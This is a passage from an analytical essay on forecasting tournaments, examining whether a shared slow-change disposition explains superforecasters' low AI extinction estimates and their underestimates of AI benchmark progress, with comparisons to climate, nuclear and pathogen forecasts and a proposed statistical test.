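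The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals that humans wiped out on most continents. Both groups accepted the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. Skeptics found it extraordinary that AI would end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants found it extraordinary that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than they are.

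The groups also started from opposite assumptions about which outcome requires several things to happen together. Skeptics thought extinction did, and three of them named this as their biggest disagreement with the other side. Many of the concerned participants thought survival did. One of them, called Teshi in the report, described the two assumptions as "default-success" and "default-failure".

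Simple arithmetic shows how much these defaults matter. Suppose extinction takes six steps, all equally likely given the ones before. Each step must have a probability of about 32% to reach the skeptics' 0.1%, and about 79% to reach the concerned group's 25%. Or suppose survival requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance given the ones before. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 27%, close to the concerned group's 25%.

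Dividing the problem into steps doesn't produce a tiny probability on its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose work some XPT participants imitated, multiplied the probabilities of four steps (65%, 80%, 40% and 65%) and got a 13.5% chance that AI systems would seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage. A skeptic who gets 0.1% must have thought that most of the steps were unlikely, and a slow-change prior is one possible reason.

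### Whether the same worldview would lower a benchmark forecast

The skeptics mostly applied their stated belief in slow change to things other than test scores, although it sounds like the common cause. One skeptic argued that people take longer than expected to adopt a new kind of product. Another said that old technologies persist because people are attached to them and younger generations take over slowly. Several thought that dangerous AI would need much better robots, which would take a long time to build and deploy.

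None of this would keep an AI system from doing well on MATH. A company only has to train a model and test it, and nobody has to buy the model, change jobs or build a robot. Someone who thinks society adopts technology slowly could therefore have forecast all the benchmark scores correctly. An expectation of slow change could have lowered those forecasts too only if it extended to the pace of research.

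A few skeptics did hold that broader view. One thought that AGI is much harder than experts believe and will take longer. Another thought an AI would have to be sentient to be dangerous, and doubted that scaling up existing models would lead to sentience, which he thought would need more complex theories of mind. These views resemble the scaling skepticism in the XPT summaries. Yet the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work, about the same as the concerned group, so doubt about AI's eventual abilities can't have been the main difference between the two groups.

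When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on the concerned side, three skeptics mentioned that AI had progressed faster than people had expected. They could grant this and still think an AI catastrophe was very unlikely, so their case for low risk didn't depend on denying recent progress. But by April 2023, GPT-4 had made that progress hard to deny, and some of them may have reasoned differently in the summer of 2022.

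Rosenberg and colleagues selected participants for the FRI study by their risk estimates, not by their forecasts of AI progress. This limits what the study can show about a common cause. It shows what some people with low risk estimates believe, but not whether people with a slow-change prior also underestimate progress on benchmarks. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, while the concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. The groups differed in training and social circle as well as worldview, and any of these could have produced the disagreement.

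"We do not know why the two groups disagree about these bigger questions," Rosenberg and colleagues wrote. They thought knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives might all play a part. The skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which could mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. But nobody gave the participants a personality test, and the nine superforecasters might be diligent about forecasting without being unusual in other ways.

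The worldview findings are also less formal than the study's probability estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues based them on what they observed while reading comments and listening to calls, and said that a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. These observations seem enough to establish that the skeptics often argued from slow change and from long chains of steps, but they are much weaker evidence that either habit caused the low estimates.

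### Unfamiliarity as a rival root

Scott Alexander suggested that many XPT participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause extinction, and he thought a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other questions wasn't long enough to absorb them. If he is right, worldview matters less. McCluskey's complaint about the tournament supports him. FRI asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

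The 2023 study was partly a test of this idea, and the results counted against it. The skeptics had reading material, time and the chance to question AI risk specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments in a way that mostly matched the other's own account. Karger told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that he thought the evidence ruled out poor engagement as the explanation. He doubted that the groups would have agreed even after 1,000 hours.

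That is good evidence against Alexander's explanation for these 11 people, but weaker evidence against it for the XPT as a whole. FRI had picked the skeptics partly because their explanations were good, so they were probably better informed than the average XPT participant. A person can also summarize an argument without taking it seriously. Three of the 11 concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the skeptics, and some people on both sides felt that the other side misunderstood them.

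Karger thought the evidence favored differences in worldview and in long-run expectations. He suggested that people might differ in how fragile or resilient they believe the world is, or in whether they expect governments to respond well to threats. Such differences could explain low estimates for both AI extinction and other disasters. But believing that the world is resilient is no reason to expect a low score on the MATH benchmark. If Karger is right about what caused the extinction estimates, something else must explain why the capability forecasts were too low.

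Ignorance of the technology might explain the slow forecasts, though some evidence of faster progress was available inside the tournament. One XPT team cited several impressive new systems, including Minerva, a Google language model that solved math problems, and noted that forecasters in an earlier tournament had underestimated progress on most benchmarks. Any members of that team who still forecast slow progress had some warning, but participants on other teams may not have seen this evidence during the early stages.

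Field's survey of AI experts makes it hard to attribute skepticism about scaling to ignorance alone. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that existing methods could produce AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Academic AI researchers averaged 2.40 and people in industry 2.29, both leaning towards disagreement. AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, although they knew slightly less about standard machine learning. People who know how the systems work may have more specific reasons to expect them to hit a limit.

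Experts in the survey who were less familiar with the arguments about danger tended to be less concerned. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others. But these relationships are modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. Squaring the correlation shows that the two answers share about 5% of their variation.

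Even this small correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample rather than from learning the arguments. They made up about 9% of respondents, and they both knew the terms and worried about the risks. Most of them came from a single fellowship program.

Field tried to separate cause from effect by randomly giving each expert one of four short passages to read. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the passages had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether months of study would change someone's mind. Still, combined with the skeptics' 80 hours, the result suggests that ignorance of the arguments is a minor cause of low extinction estimates among people who already follow the subject.

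### Distrust of theory and the missed trends

The skeptics' distrust of theory is a strong explanation for their low risk estimates. They said they would take AI risk more seriously if they saw real systems do dangerous things, and one of them compared the concerned group's scenarios to the Y2K scare, when people feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000. In 2022 and early 2023, the case that AI could cause extinction rested largely on argument, so anyone who discounted long arguments had good reason to give a low estimate.

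Distrust of long arguments might explain low estimates of extinction risk, but the forecasters' errors on benchmarks are much harder to explain this way, because extrapolating from past scores doesn't take a long argument. To forecast slow progress, a forecaster had to believe that something would make scores break from the trend.

Some people distrust extrapolated trends as much as they distrust theory. In Field's survey, one respondent wrote that anyone with a scientific brain knows you can't extrapolate from a set of data points, because otherwise it would be easy to get rich on the stock market. Another compared a passage's projections of AI progress to Kurzweil's. In the 2023 study, a concerned participant summarized part of the skeptics' case as doubt about extending trend lines. Such distrust could lower both benchmark forecasts and extinction estimates, since many arguments for AI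 risk begin with a chart of rapid progress.

There is little evidence that the skeptics themselves thought this way. That summary came from someone on the other side, and the skeptics didn't list doubt about trend lines among their own best arguments. At least one of them was willing to extrapolate from trends. When she had to forecast the price of computing power, she said she was mostly relying on rough estimates of current trends.

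Skepticism about scaling can itself rest on theory. The skeptic who thought that AI would need more complex theories of mind put a theoretical argument above the trend, and so did McCluskey's teammate, who thought that machines might never grasp cause and effect. Yet the first skeptic rejected theoretical reasons to expect disaster. If one disposition explains that pattern, it looks more like a preference for the conclusion that little will change than a distrust of theoretical arguments.

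### Reasons that come after the number

All of this assumes that the reasons forecasters give are what led to their forecasts. A forecaster may instead find the idea of AI extinction absurd, write down 0.1%, and only then look for a reason. Rosenberg and colleagues raised this possibility when they wondered how much of the disagreement came from arguments, and how much from worldviews that people find hard to put into words or from motives unrelated to the evidence.

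The XPT's prizes for helpful comments may have made this worse, because they rewarded convincing reasons even if those reasons had little to do with how the forecaster reached the number. In the 2023 study, participants named their best arguments at the end of eight weeks of discussion. The three skeptics who put the long chain of steps first may each have held that objection from the start, or picked it up from one another because it was easy to defend.

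If forecasters invented their reasons after making their forecasts, those reasons could mislead us in either direction. Someone with a strong prior that the world changes slowly might never mention it because it seems too obvious to write down. They might talk about remote islands when discussing extinction and the limits of deep learning when discussing benchmarks, so their reasons would look separate even though one disposition had lowered both numbers. Someone who made a low forecast for a different reason might still add that "the world changes slowly", because it sounds like a respectable argument for almost any low forecast.

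## Comparing the same forecasters on climate, nuclear and biological questions

The XPT asked the same people about clean energy, nuclear weapons and disease as well as AI. Doubts about scaling should affect only their answers on AI, while a general expectation that change is slow should also lower their forecasts for other technologies and threats.

### Climate technology

Two of the climate questions were about technologies that were still expensive and rare in 2022. One was about the cost of making hydrogen with renewable electricity, and the other was about direct air capture, in which machines remove carbon dioxide from the air. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the median forecasts for 2024 with what happened.

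| | Result in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide removed by direct air capture, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Both groups were far too optimistic about direct air capture. The superforecasters expected it to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide as it did, and the experts expected 60 times as much. People who assume that every technology improves slowly would not have made these forecasts.

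Direct air capture provides better evidence than hydrogen. FRI's summary doesn't give the price of hydrogen in 2022, so an unforeseen price rise could explain part of the error in the hydrogen forecast. The amount removed by direct air capture can't be negative, so unless it fell after 2022, a forecast of no change would have been wrong by at most 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters were wrong by 0.31 million.

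The results count against superforecasters having a slow-change prior strong enough to make them underestimate progress everywhere. But they cover only two questions, and a person with a mild slow-change prior could still be misled by ambitious plans for a new industry.

### Too little change, or less change than the experts expected

The slow-change explanation could mean that superforecasters always expect too little change, which the climate results contradict. It could also mean that they expect less change than experts do, whether or not the experts are right.

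Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both climate technology and AI. They predicted a smaller fall in the price of hydrogen and less direct air capture, and they gave lower odds to the AI results. Expecting less change made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI, which may be one reason the two groups were similarly accurate overall.

An earlier set of AI forecasts shows the same difference. Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote *AI forecasting two years in*, compared his own predictions of benchmark scores with those from two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Hypermind. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the superforecasters on Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt's predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the most accurate.

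However, superforecasters and experts barely differed on some longer-range AI questions, such as what AI would score on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2030. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post about the XPT, *The Extinction Tournament*, quotes this finding from FRI. This may be because scores can't exceed 100%, so people who disagree about the speed of progress may still predict similar scores for 2030. On a question without such a ceiling, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while domain experts gave 9%.

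Superforecasters also expected more than the experts on several questions about weapons and disease, which suggests that they don't simply expect less of everything. They forecast 11 countries with nuclear weapons by 2050, while the nuclear specialists forecast 10. Only three specialists answered that question, so the difference could easily be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the nuclear forecasts is that superforecasters expected more proliferation and less conflict. Superforecasters also expected slightly more laboratory leaks that kill over 1,000 people by 2050 than the biorisk experts did (0.68 compared with 0.5).

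### Two rules that need no judgment

FRI also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

The choice of questions helped the rules, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For example, superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024, and nuclear specialists gave 2%. No such attack happened, so the no-change rule's answer of zero was slightly more accurate than both. Someone who really did assume that nothing much happens would have done well on questions like this.

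The forecasters may have lost to the no-change rule by making errors in both directions, rather than by expecting too much change in general. Taking the median of many forecasts cancels some of these errors, and FRI found that it improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual scores were spread. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

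Taking the median doesn't cancel an error that most people make in the same direction. Most forecasters erred in one direction on AI training costs and in the opposite direction on climate technology. Random scatter made individual forecasters less accurate than a simple rule, but it doesn't fully explain their mistakes on these subjects.

FRI's summary gives the rules' results for all 38 questions together, not for AI separately. But judging by the outcomes, the no-change rule must have done badly on AI. It would have kept the benchmark scores at their 2022 levels and given a gold medal at the IMO a 0% chance, which is even less accurate than the superforecasters' 2.3%.

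Training costs are another case in which the superforecasters expected change in AI, but not enough of it. Astral Codex Ten cites a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. If the leak was right, a no-change forecast based on some participants' figure of $10 million was too low by a factor of more than six, while the superforecasters' $35 million was too low by a factor of at least 1.8.

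The trend rule's record on AI is less clear, because a forecaster has to choose which trend to extend. Extending several years of flat training costs gives a forecast of about $10 million again, but extending the growth in training computation suggests a much more expensive model. There was no series of AI medals at the IMO to extend, so the trend rule would also have predicted no gold. It probably did best on the three benchmarks, where scores had been rising.

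Even a rising trend is hard to extend when scores are near the top of a benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a later survey that included SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best score was 72% when the survey began. Some forecasters reasoned that scores usually rise quickly at that stage and predicted about 90%. The result was about 80%, so they did no better than someone who had predicted no change.

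### Extinction and catastrophe from other causes

The superforecasters' median extinction estimates for 2100 were lower than the specialists' for every threat in the table. Doubts about scaling can't explain the gaps on nuclear weapons and pathogens.

| Threat | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: domain experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
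| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the figures for pathogens come from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The domain experts are different people for each threat: about 30 AI specialists, 13 nuclear specialists and only seven biorisk experts. Eighty-eight superforecasters answered the AI and nuclear questions. (FRI's posts disagree about the tournament's overall split. Some count 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but since 88 superforecasters answered these questions, the reverse count of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts must be right.)

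The hundredfold gap between superforecasters and experts on engineered pathogens is the least reliable of these gaps. FRI worried that discussing this threat might give someone dangerous ideas, so it asked about the threat only in surveys before and after the tournament. In the first survey, the gap was probably closer to tenfold. By the second, the superforecasters' median extinction estimate had fallen about tenfold, while the experts' had risen slightly. Half of the 14 biorisk experts who answered the first survey didn't answer the second.

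Specialists and superforecasters disagreed most, in percentage points, about AI. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed by almost 10 points for AI and four for nuclear weapons. Karger and colleagues also conclude that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. In relative terms, however, the gaps on extinction were almost the same for AI and nuclear weapons. The AI specialists' estimate was 7.9 times the superforecasters', and the nuclear specialists' was 7.4 times.

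### Whether people who fear one threat fear the others

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. It called these estimates "highly correlated" but didn't give a coefficient in its announcement.

We wouldn't expect this pattern if people's AI estimates differed only because of their views about AI. Someone who thinks the world is fragile, or that extreme outcomes are common, would give high estimates for all three threats. One reader of the announcement suggested this could come from personality, with anxious people more likely to see the world as dangerous, but FRI hadn't tested that.

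Group membership could explain some of the correlation, since superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts on most threats. The effective altruism movement could have a similar effect, because its members have discussed AI, pandemics and nuclear war together for years.

FRI also found that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every kind of risk. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports that the median estimate of AI extinction risk was 0.088% among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this, and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI specialists, a group of only five people. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting superforecasters, but no better at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so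 their advantage may come from knowing one another's views. The lower estimates from people who predicted others well fit the explanation that people adopt views from those they trust, but could also mean that people with good judgment think risks are lower.

Superforecasters evidently don't give small percentages for everything they consider unlikely. Williams reports a question that asked what share of an expert panel would agree that the United States had a biological weapons program at some time between 2022 and 2050. Superforecasters said 30% and biorisk experts said 8.5%. Superforecasters could still have a habit of giving tiny numbers for catastrophes, which people have much less practice forecasting.

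The correlation between risk estimates is evidence that something general affects how people judge catastrophes, but it doesn't show that the same thing lowered their benchmark forecasts.

### How much remains for views about AI to explain

A rough calculation can show how much of the groups' disagreement about AI risk might come from a general disposition. Suppose that superforecasters divide the specialists' estimate for every threat by the same number. For extinction, the nuclear estimates give 7.4 as that number. Dividing the AI specialists' 3% by 7.4 gives 0.40%, almost the same as the superforecasters' 0.38%. On this calculation, the superforecasters' views about AI in particular would explain almost none of the disagreement.

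The result is different for catastrophe. The nuclear specialists' estimate was only twice the superforecasters'. Halving the AI specialists' 12% to adjust for a gap of that size gives 6%, which is still about 2.8 times the superforecasters' 2.13%.

The catastrophe calculation is probably more informative, because the extinction gaps seem to come from different disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups differed less about whether nuclear war would happen than about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and makes crops fail. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate shows roughly how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction. For nuclear weapons, the result is about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for specialists, a large relative difference.

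For AI, the same division gives 18% for superforecasters and 25% for specialists, so most of their disagreement is about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. These percentages are approximate, because dividing one median by another doesn't give any particular person's view. XPT teams often mentioned the difficulty of reaching people on remote islands. This may help explain why both groups' extinction estimates were low, but it explains little of the gap between them on AI.

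The order of the threats also suggests that superforecasters judged AI differently. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, while domain experts thought an AI catastrophe was more likely. If the superforecasters had only lowered every estimate by the same factor, the order would have stayed the same. But people may choose to study a threat because they already think it is serious, which makes it harder to compare specialists in different fields. Nuclear specialists, for example, put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, while experts in other fields put it at 0.19%. So superforecasters may look generally cautious partly because specialists worry more about their own subjects.

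A general disposition might also affect estimates of some threats more than others. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander observes that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers where there was clear past data, but disagreed about things that had never happened. The catastrophe estimates fit this pattern fairly well. The groups nearly agreed on natural pathogens, which have killed people throughout history. The experts' estimates were twice the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons, almost four times for engineered pathogens and more than five times for AI.

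A prior that the world changes slowly could produce that order without special doubts about AI, because an AI catastrophe would require more change in the world than a nuclear war would. Distrust of theoretical arguments could also produce it, and either would explain some of the remaining factor of 2.8. But with only four threats to compare, it is easy to find a pattern after seeing the numbers.

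The forecasts for natural pandemics suggest that a slow-change prior combines two assumptions, that extreme outcomes are rare and that the future will resemble the past. The superforecasters made the first but not the second. Several teams calculated that the historical rate implied a 20–24% chance of a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.63%, even further below the historical rate than the biorisk experts' 8.14%. Teams gave better medicine and faster vaccines among their reasons for going lower.

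Expecting extreme outcomes to be rare explains a low extinction estimate better than it explains a low benchmark forecast. It also can't explain why both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Whatever led the experts to underestimate it didn't make them cautious about hydrogen or direct air capture, where they expected even more progress than the superforecasters did.

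## Testing whether the two judgments vary together from person to person

Most of the comparisons so far have set the superforecasters' median against the experts' median. Superforecasters gave lower odds to AI progress and a lower estimate of extinction risk, but with only two groups, any traits that differ between them will appear related. For example, superforecasters were also less likely than experts to drop out of the tournament and less likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup. The group figures therefore support a link between staying in the tournament and giving a low estimate of extinction risk as well as they support a link between the two judgments.

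Testing for a shared disposition requires comparing people within the same group. If there is one, the superforecasters who expected the least AI progress should also tend to have given the lowest estimates of extinction risk.

### Why pooling the participants doesn't help

Putting everyone in one sample to test whether people who expected less AI progress also saw less risk would bring the difference between the groups back in. A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers go together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the two answers are unrelated within each group. One group's average is one standard deviation higher than the other's on both answers, so the group averages are half a standard deviation above and below the overall average on each.

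The covariance, the average product of people's distances from the overall averages, is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each answer has a total variance of 1.25, with 1 from differences within the groups and 0.25 from the difference between them. The pooled correlation is therefore 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.20, even though nobody's view of AI progress has anything to do with their view of extinction.

The 80 experts were also a mixed group. They included 32 AI specialists, 15 people who study long-run risks in general, 12 specialists in biorisk, 12 in nuclear risk and nine in climate, according to a passage of the tournament report that a reader quoted beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. If the general-risk specialists gave higher numbers than the climate specialists on both kinds of question, that alone would produce a correlation among the experts.

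Superforecasters are a cleaner group to test than the experts because fewer of them work on existential risk, though some do. About 11% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 44% of the experts.

### Accuracy and risk estimates in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute has published one person-by-person comparison that bears on the question. After 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, it scored each participant's accuracy and compared the score with that person's estimates of several risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. None was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced correlations of that size.

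FRI also sorted the participants by accuracy into four equal groups and calculated the median risk estimate in each. It estimated the uncertainty of each median with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of people from the group, allowing repeats, and records how much the median varies across the samples. FRI concluded that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

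The least accurate people did not give the lowest extinction estimates. Even so, one disposition could have made people miss the AI results and also lowered their extinction estimates, as long as it didn't make them less accurate overall. An accuracy score doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low, and FRI's scores combined questions about AI with questions about nuclear weapons, bioweapons and clean energy. Someone who assumes the world changes slowly could lose points on AI and gain them back on other topics.

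### Two forecasters with the same score

An invented example shows how the effects can cancel out. Nora and Omar forecast 20 events. Four are AI results, and all four happen. The other 16 are rare events such as nuclear attacks, and none happens. Nora assumes the world changes slowly and gives every event a 10% chance. Omar expects more change and gives every event 30%. The penalty is again (1 − *p*)² for an event that happens and *p*² for one that doesn't, so lower totals are better.

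| | Penalty on the 4 AI results | Penalty on the 16 other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, 10% on everything | 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 | 16 × 0.01 = 0.16 | 3.40 |
| Omar, 30% on everything | 4 × 0.49 = 1.96 | 16 × 0.09 = 1.44 | 3.40 |

Nora and Omar have identical accuracy scores. Suppose that Nora puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% and Omar puts it at 3%, for the same reason that they differ on everything else. Someone who looked only at those scores would find no difference that corresponds to the gap between their risk estimates.

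Sorting people into quartiles by accuracy wouldn't reveal a shared disposition either. If many forecasters like Nora and Omar were spread evenly between giving every event 0% and giving every event 40%, those who said 20% would score best, because a fifth of the events happened. The most accurate quartile would therefore contain people from the middle of the range, with middling extinction estimates. The least accurate quartile would contain people from both ends, with the lowest and highest extinction estimates, and its median would fall somewhere between them. The median extinction estimates could look flat across the quartiles even though a single disposition determined every answer.

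This could have happened in the XPT, because assuming little change helped forecasters on questions about rare events and direct air capture but hurt them on questions about AI. The gains and losses would cancel exactly, as they do for Nora and Omar, only by coincidence. But even partial cancellation would shrink a correlation that was small to begin with.

*All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found a similar pattern in economists' forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. Some forecasters did relatively better in calm periods and others in volatile ones, so a forecaster's apparent skill depends partly on the kind of period in which they were scored. General skill also exists, because forecasters who did well on one variable or time horizon tended to do well on others. However, economic forecasts don't extend anywhere near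 2100.

FRI's result still counts against the idea that low extinction estimates come mostly from people who are poor forecasters in general, and equally against the idea that they come mostly from the best forecasters. But this conclusion is limited because the participants were all fairly good. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. Skill could affect judgments of risk across the whole population and still make little difference within such a select group.

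### A test that keeps the direction

A better test would use the signed error, which records how far a forecast missed and in which direction. If an AI system scored 90 on a benchmark, a forecaster who predicted 60 would have a signed error of −30, and one who predicted 100 would have a signed error of +10. The test would be whether people with more negative errors on the AI questions gave lower extinction estimates.

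Averaging errors in test points with errors in dollars requires a common scale. The simplest method is to divide each error by the standard deviation of all forecasts on that question. Participants also answered different sets of questions. Nearly everyone was far too pessimistic about the IMO gold medal, so a person who answered that question would look more pessimistic than someone who skipped it. Measuring each forecast from the average forecast on the same question corrects for this.

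After that correction, the actual result no longer affects the calculation. The outcome of a question is the same for everyone who answers it, so subtracting it shifts all their errors by the same amount and doesn't change who was more optimistic than whom. FRI could therefore have run this test in November 2022, as soon as the tournament ended. The results that came in by 2025 were needed only to show that the pessimistic end of the range was the wrong one.

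The full version of the test is a regression, run separately for superforecasters and experts:

log(extinction estimate) = *a* + *b* × (signed error on AI) + *c* × log(estimates of other risks) + *d* × (knowledge of AI) + noise

Here *b* is the number of interest. It shows how much higher the extinction estimates are among people who expected more from AI, when those people are otherwise alike in how much they worry about nuclear war and pandemics and in how much they know about AI. Comparing *b* with and without the two controls helps to separate the explanations:

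- If doubts about scaling lower the extinction estimate by making powerful AI seem less likely, *b* should be positive and should stay about the same after adding the controls.
- A slow-change prior should also make *b* positive, but *b* should shrink a lot after adding the estimates of other risks, because the prior lowers those too.
- If unfamiliarity with AI is responsible, *b* should shrink after adding knowledge of AI.
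- Separate reasons for the two judgments should leave *b* near zero from the start.

Controlling for other risks matters because participants who feared one threat tended to fear the others. But the control will be imperfect, because an estimate of nuclear risk reflects what someone knows about missiles as well as how they think the world changes. Some of the effect of the slow-change prior will therefore remain and look like an effect of scaling doubts.

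It also isn't obvious how to measure knowledge of AI. A short quiz about how language models work, with a few questions about recent results, would be better than counting hours spent working on existential risk, since people may put in those hours because they are already worried.

### Why the test needs logarithms, and what to do about zeros

The XPT's extinction estimates vary widely. FRI put the individual forecasts online, and *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reanalyzes 163 answers about AI extinction by 2100. The figures here are converted from the yearly rates in that paper. The middle 90% of the nonzero answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. The lowest was about one in 100 billion and the highest about 92%.

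If the test used plain percentages, the few people with the highest estimates would decide the result. The gap between 20% and 37% would affect the result far more than the gap between 0.001% and 1%, although the second pair of forecasters disagree by a factor of a thousand. A logarithmic scale suits these answers better because it places equal ratios at equal distances.

Zero has no logarithm, and seven of the 163 answers were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Dropping those answers would remove some of the most skeptical people from a test about skepticism. The analyst could instead replace each zero with a tiny number, but the result could depend on whether that number is, say, one in a billion or one in a quadrillion.

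Logarithms also give extremely small answers a lot of influence. On a log scale, one in 100 billion is as far from one in a million as one in 100,000 is from certainty, and it's hard to believe that anyone's opinions about AI are that precise. A sensible check is to replace the estimates with their ranks, from lowest to highest. All the zeros then tie for the lowest rank, and the distances between the other estimates no longer matter.

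The individual forecasts are public, so anyone comfortable with statistics could attempt most of this. Nobody seems to have published the signed-error test, with or without the controls.

### How many people it would take

Even if someone runs the test, the XPT may be too small to give a clear answer. Suppose, for example, that a disposition has a loading of 0.6 on both judgments, meaning that someone one standard deviation higher on the disposition is, on average, 0.6 standard deviations higher on each judgment. If nothing else connects the two judgments, their true correlation is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

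A study would see less than that, because it measures both judgments with noise. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. Assume a reliability of 0.4 for signed error, since each person answered only a handful of AI questions, and 0.8 for the extinction estimate. Then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other) = 0.36 × √(0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.20.

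This is as large as the false correlation from pooling two groups in the earlier example, which is why keeping the groups apart matters so much.

With 80 people, the 95% margin of error on a correlation is about 0.22 in either direction. A study that found exactly the expected 0.20 would have a range of roughly −0.02 to 0.40, and would have to report that the result wasn't statistically significant. A study of that size would detect the correlation only about 43% of the time. The number of people required to detect it 80% of the time is approximately

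*n* = 3 + (2.80 ÷ *z*)², where *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)].

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of success. For *r* = 0.20, *z* is 0.203 and *n* is 194. The next table gives *n* for weaker and stronger dispositions, assuming the same reliabilities.

| Loading on each judgment | True correlation | Correlation the study would see | People needed |
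|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.09 | about 970 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.20 | about 194 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 | about 59 |

Data from the superforecasters alone could probably confirm a very strong shared disposition, but would often miss a moderate one. In a sample of 80 people, a positive correlation must exceed 0.22 to be statistically significant, so if the expected correlation is 0.20, every significant positive result would overstate it.

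Real samples could be even smaller, because participants didn't answer every question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts forecast the date of advanced AI. With 33 people, the margin of error for a correlation is about 0.34, and the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 is only one in five.

The controls would increase the required sample size. If adding the estimates of other risks cut the expected correlation from 0.20 to 0.10, the test would need more than 780 people. That would make it much harder to tell a slow-change prior from scaling doubts, because the test distinguishes them by the drop in *b*.

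An analyst could still get more out of the existing data by subtracting each group's average from its members' answers and then combining the groups. This removes the false correlation created by differences between groups and keeps the larger sample. If all 163 people who estimated AI extinction risk had also answered some AI questions, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 would rise to about 73%.

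Another way is to use more AI questions for each person. Since the test doesn't depend on the outcomes, it can include unresolved forecasts for 2030. Doubling the number of similar questions would raise the reliability of signed error from 0.4 to about 0.57 and cut the number of people needed to roughly 130. But the added questions should be about things like benchmark scores. Many people already use a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive in their reasoning about extinction, so that forecast would correlate with their risk estimates even if they had no general disposition.

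### The most worried participants

In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but their short-range forecasts were not especially extreme. This seems at first to count against a common cause, because if one disposition governed both kinds of forecast, these people would presumably have stood out on both.

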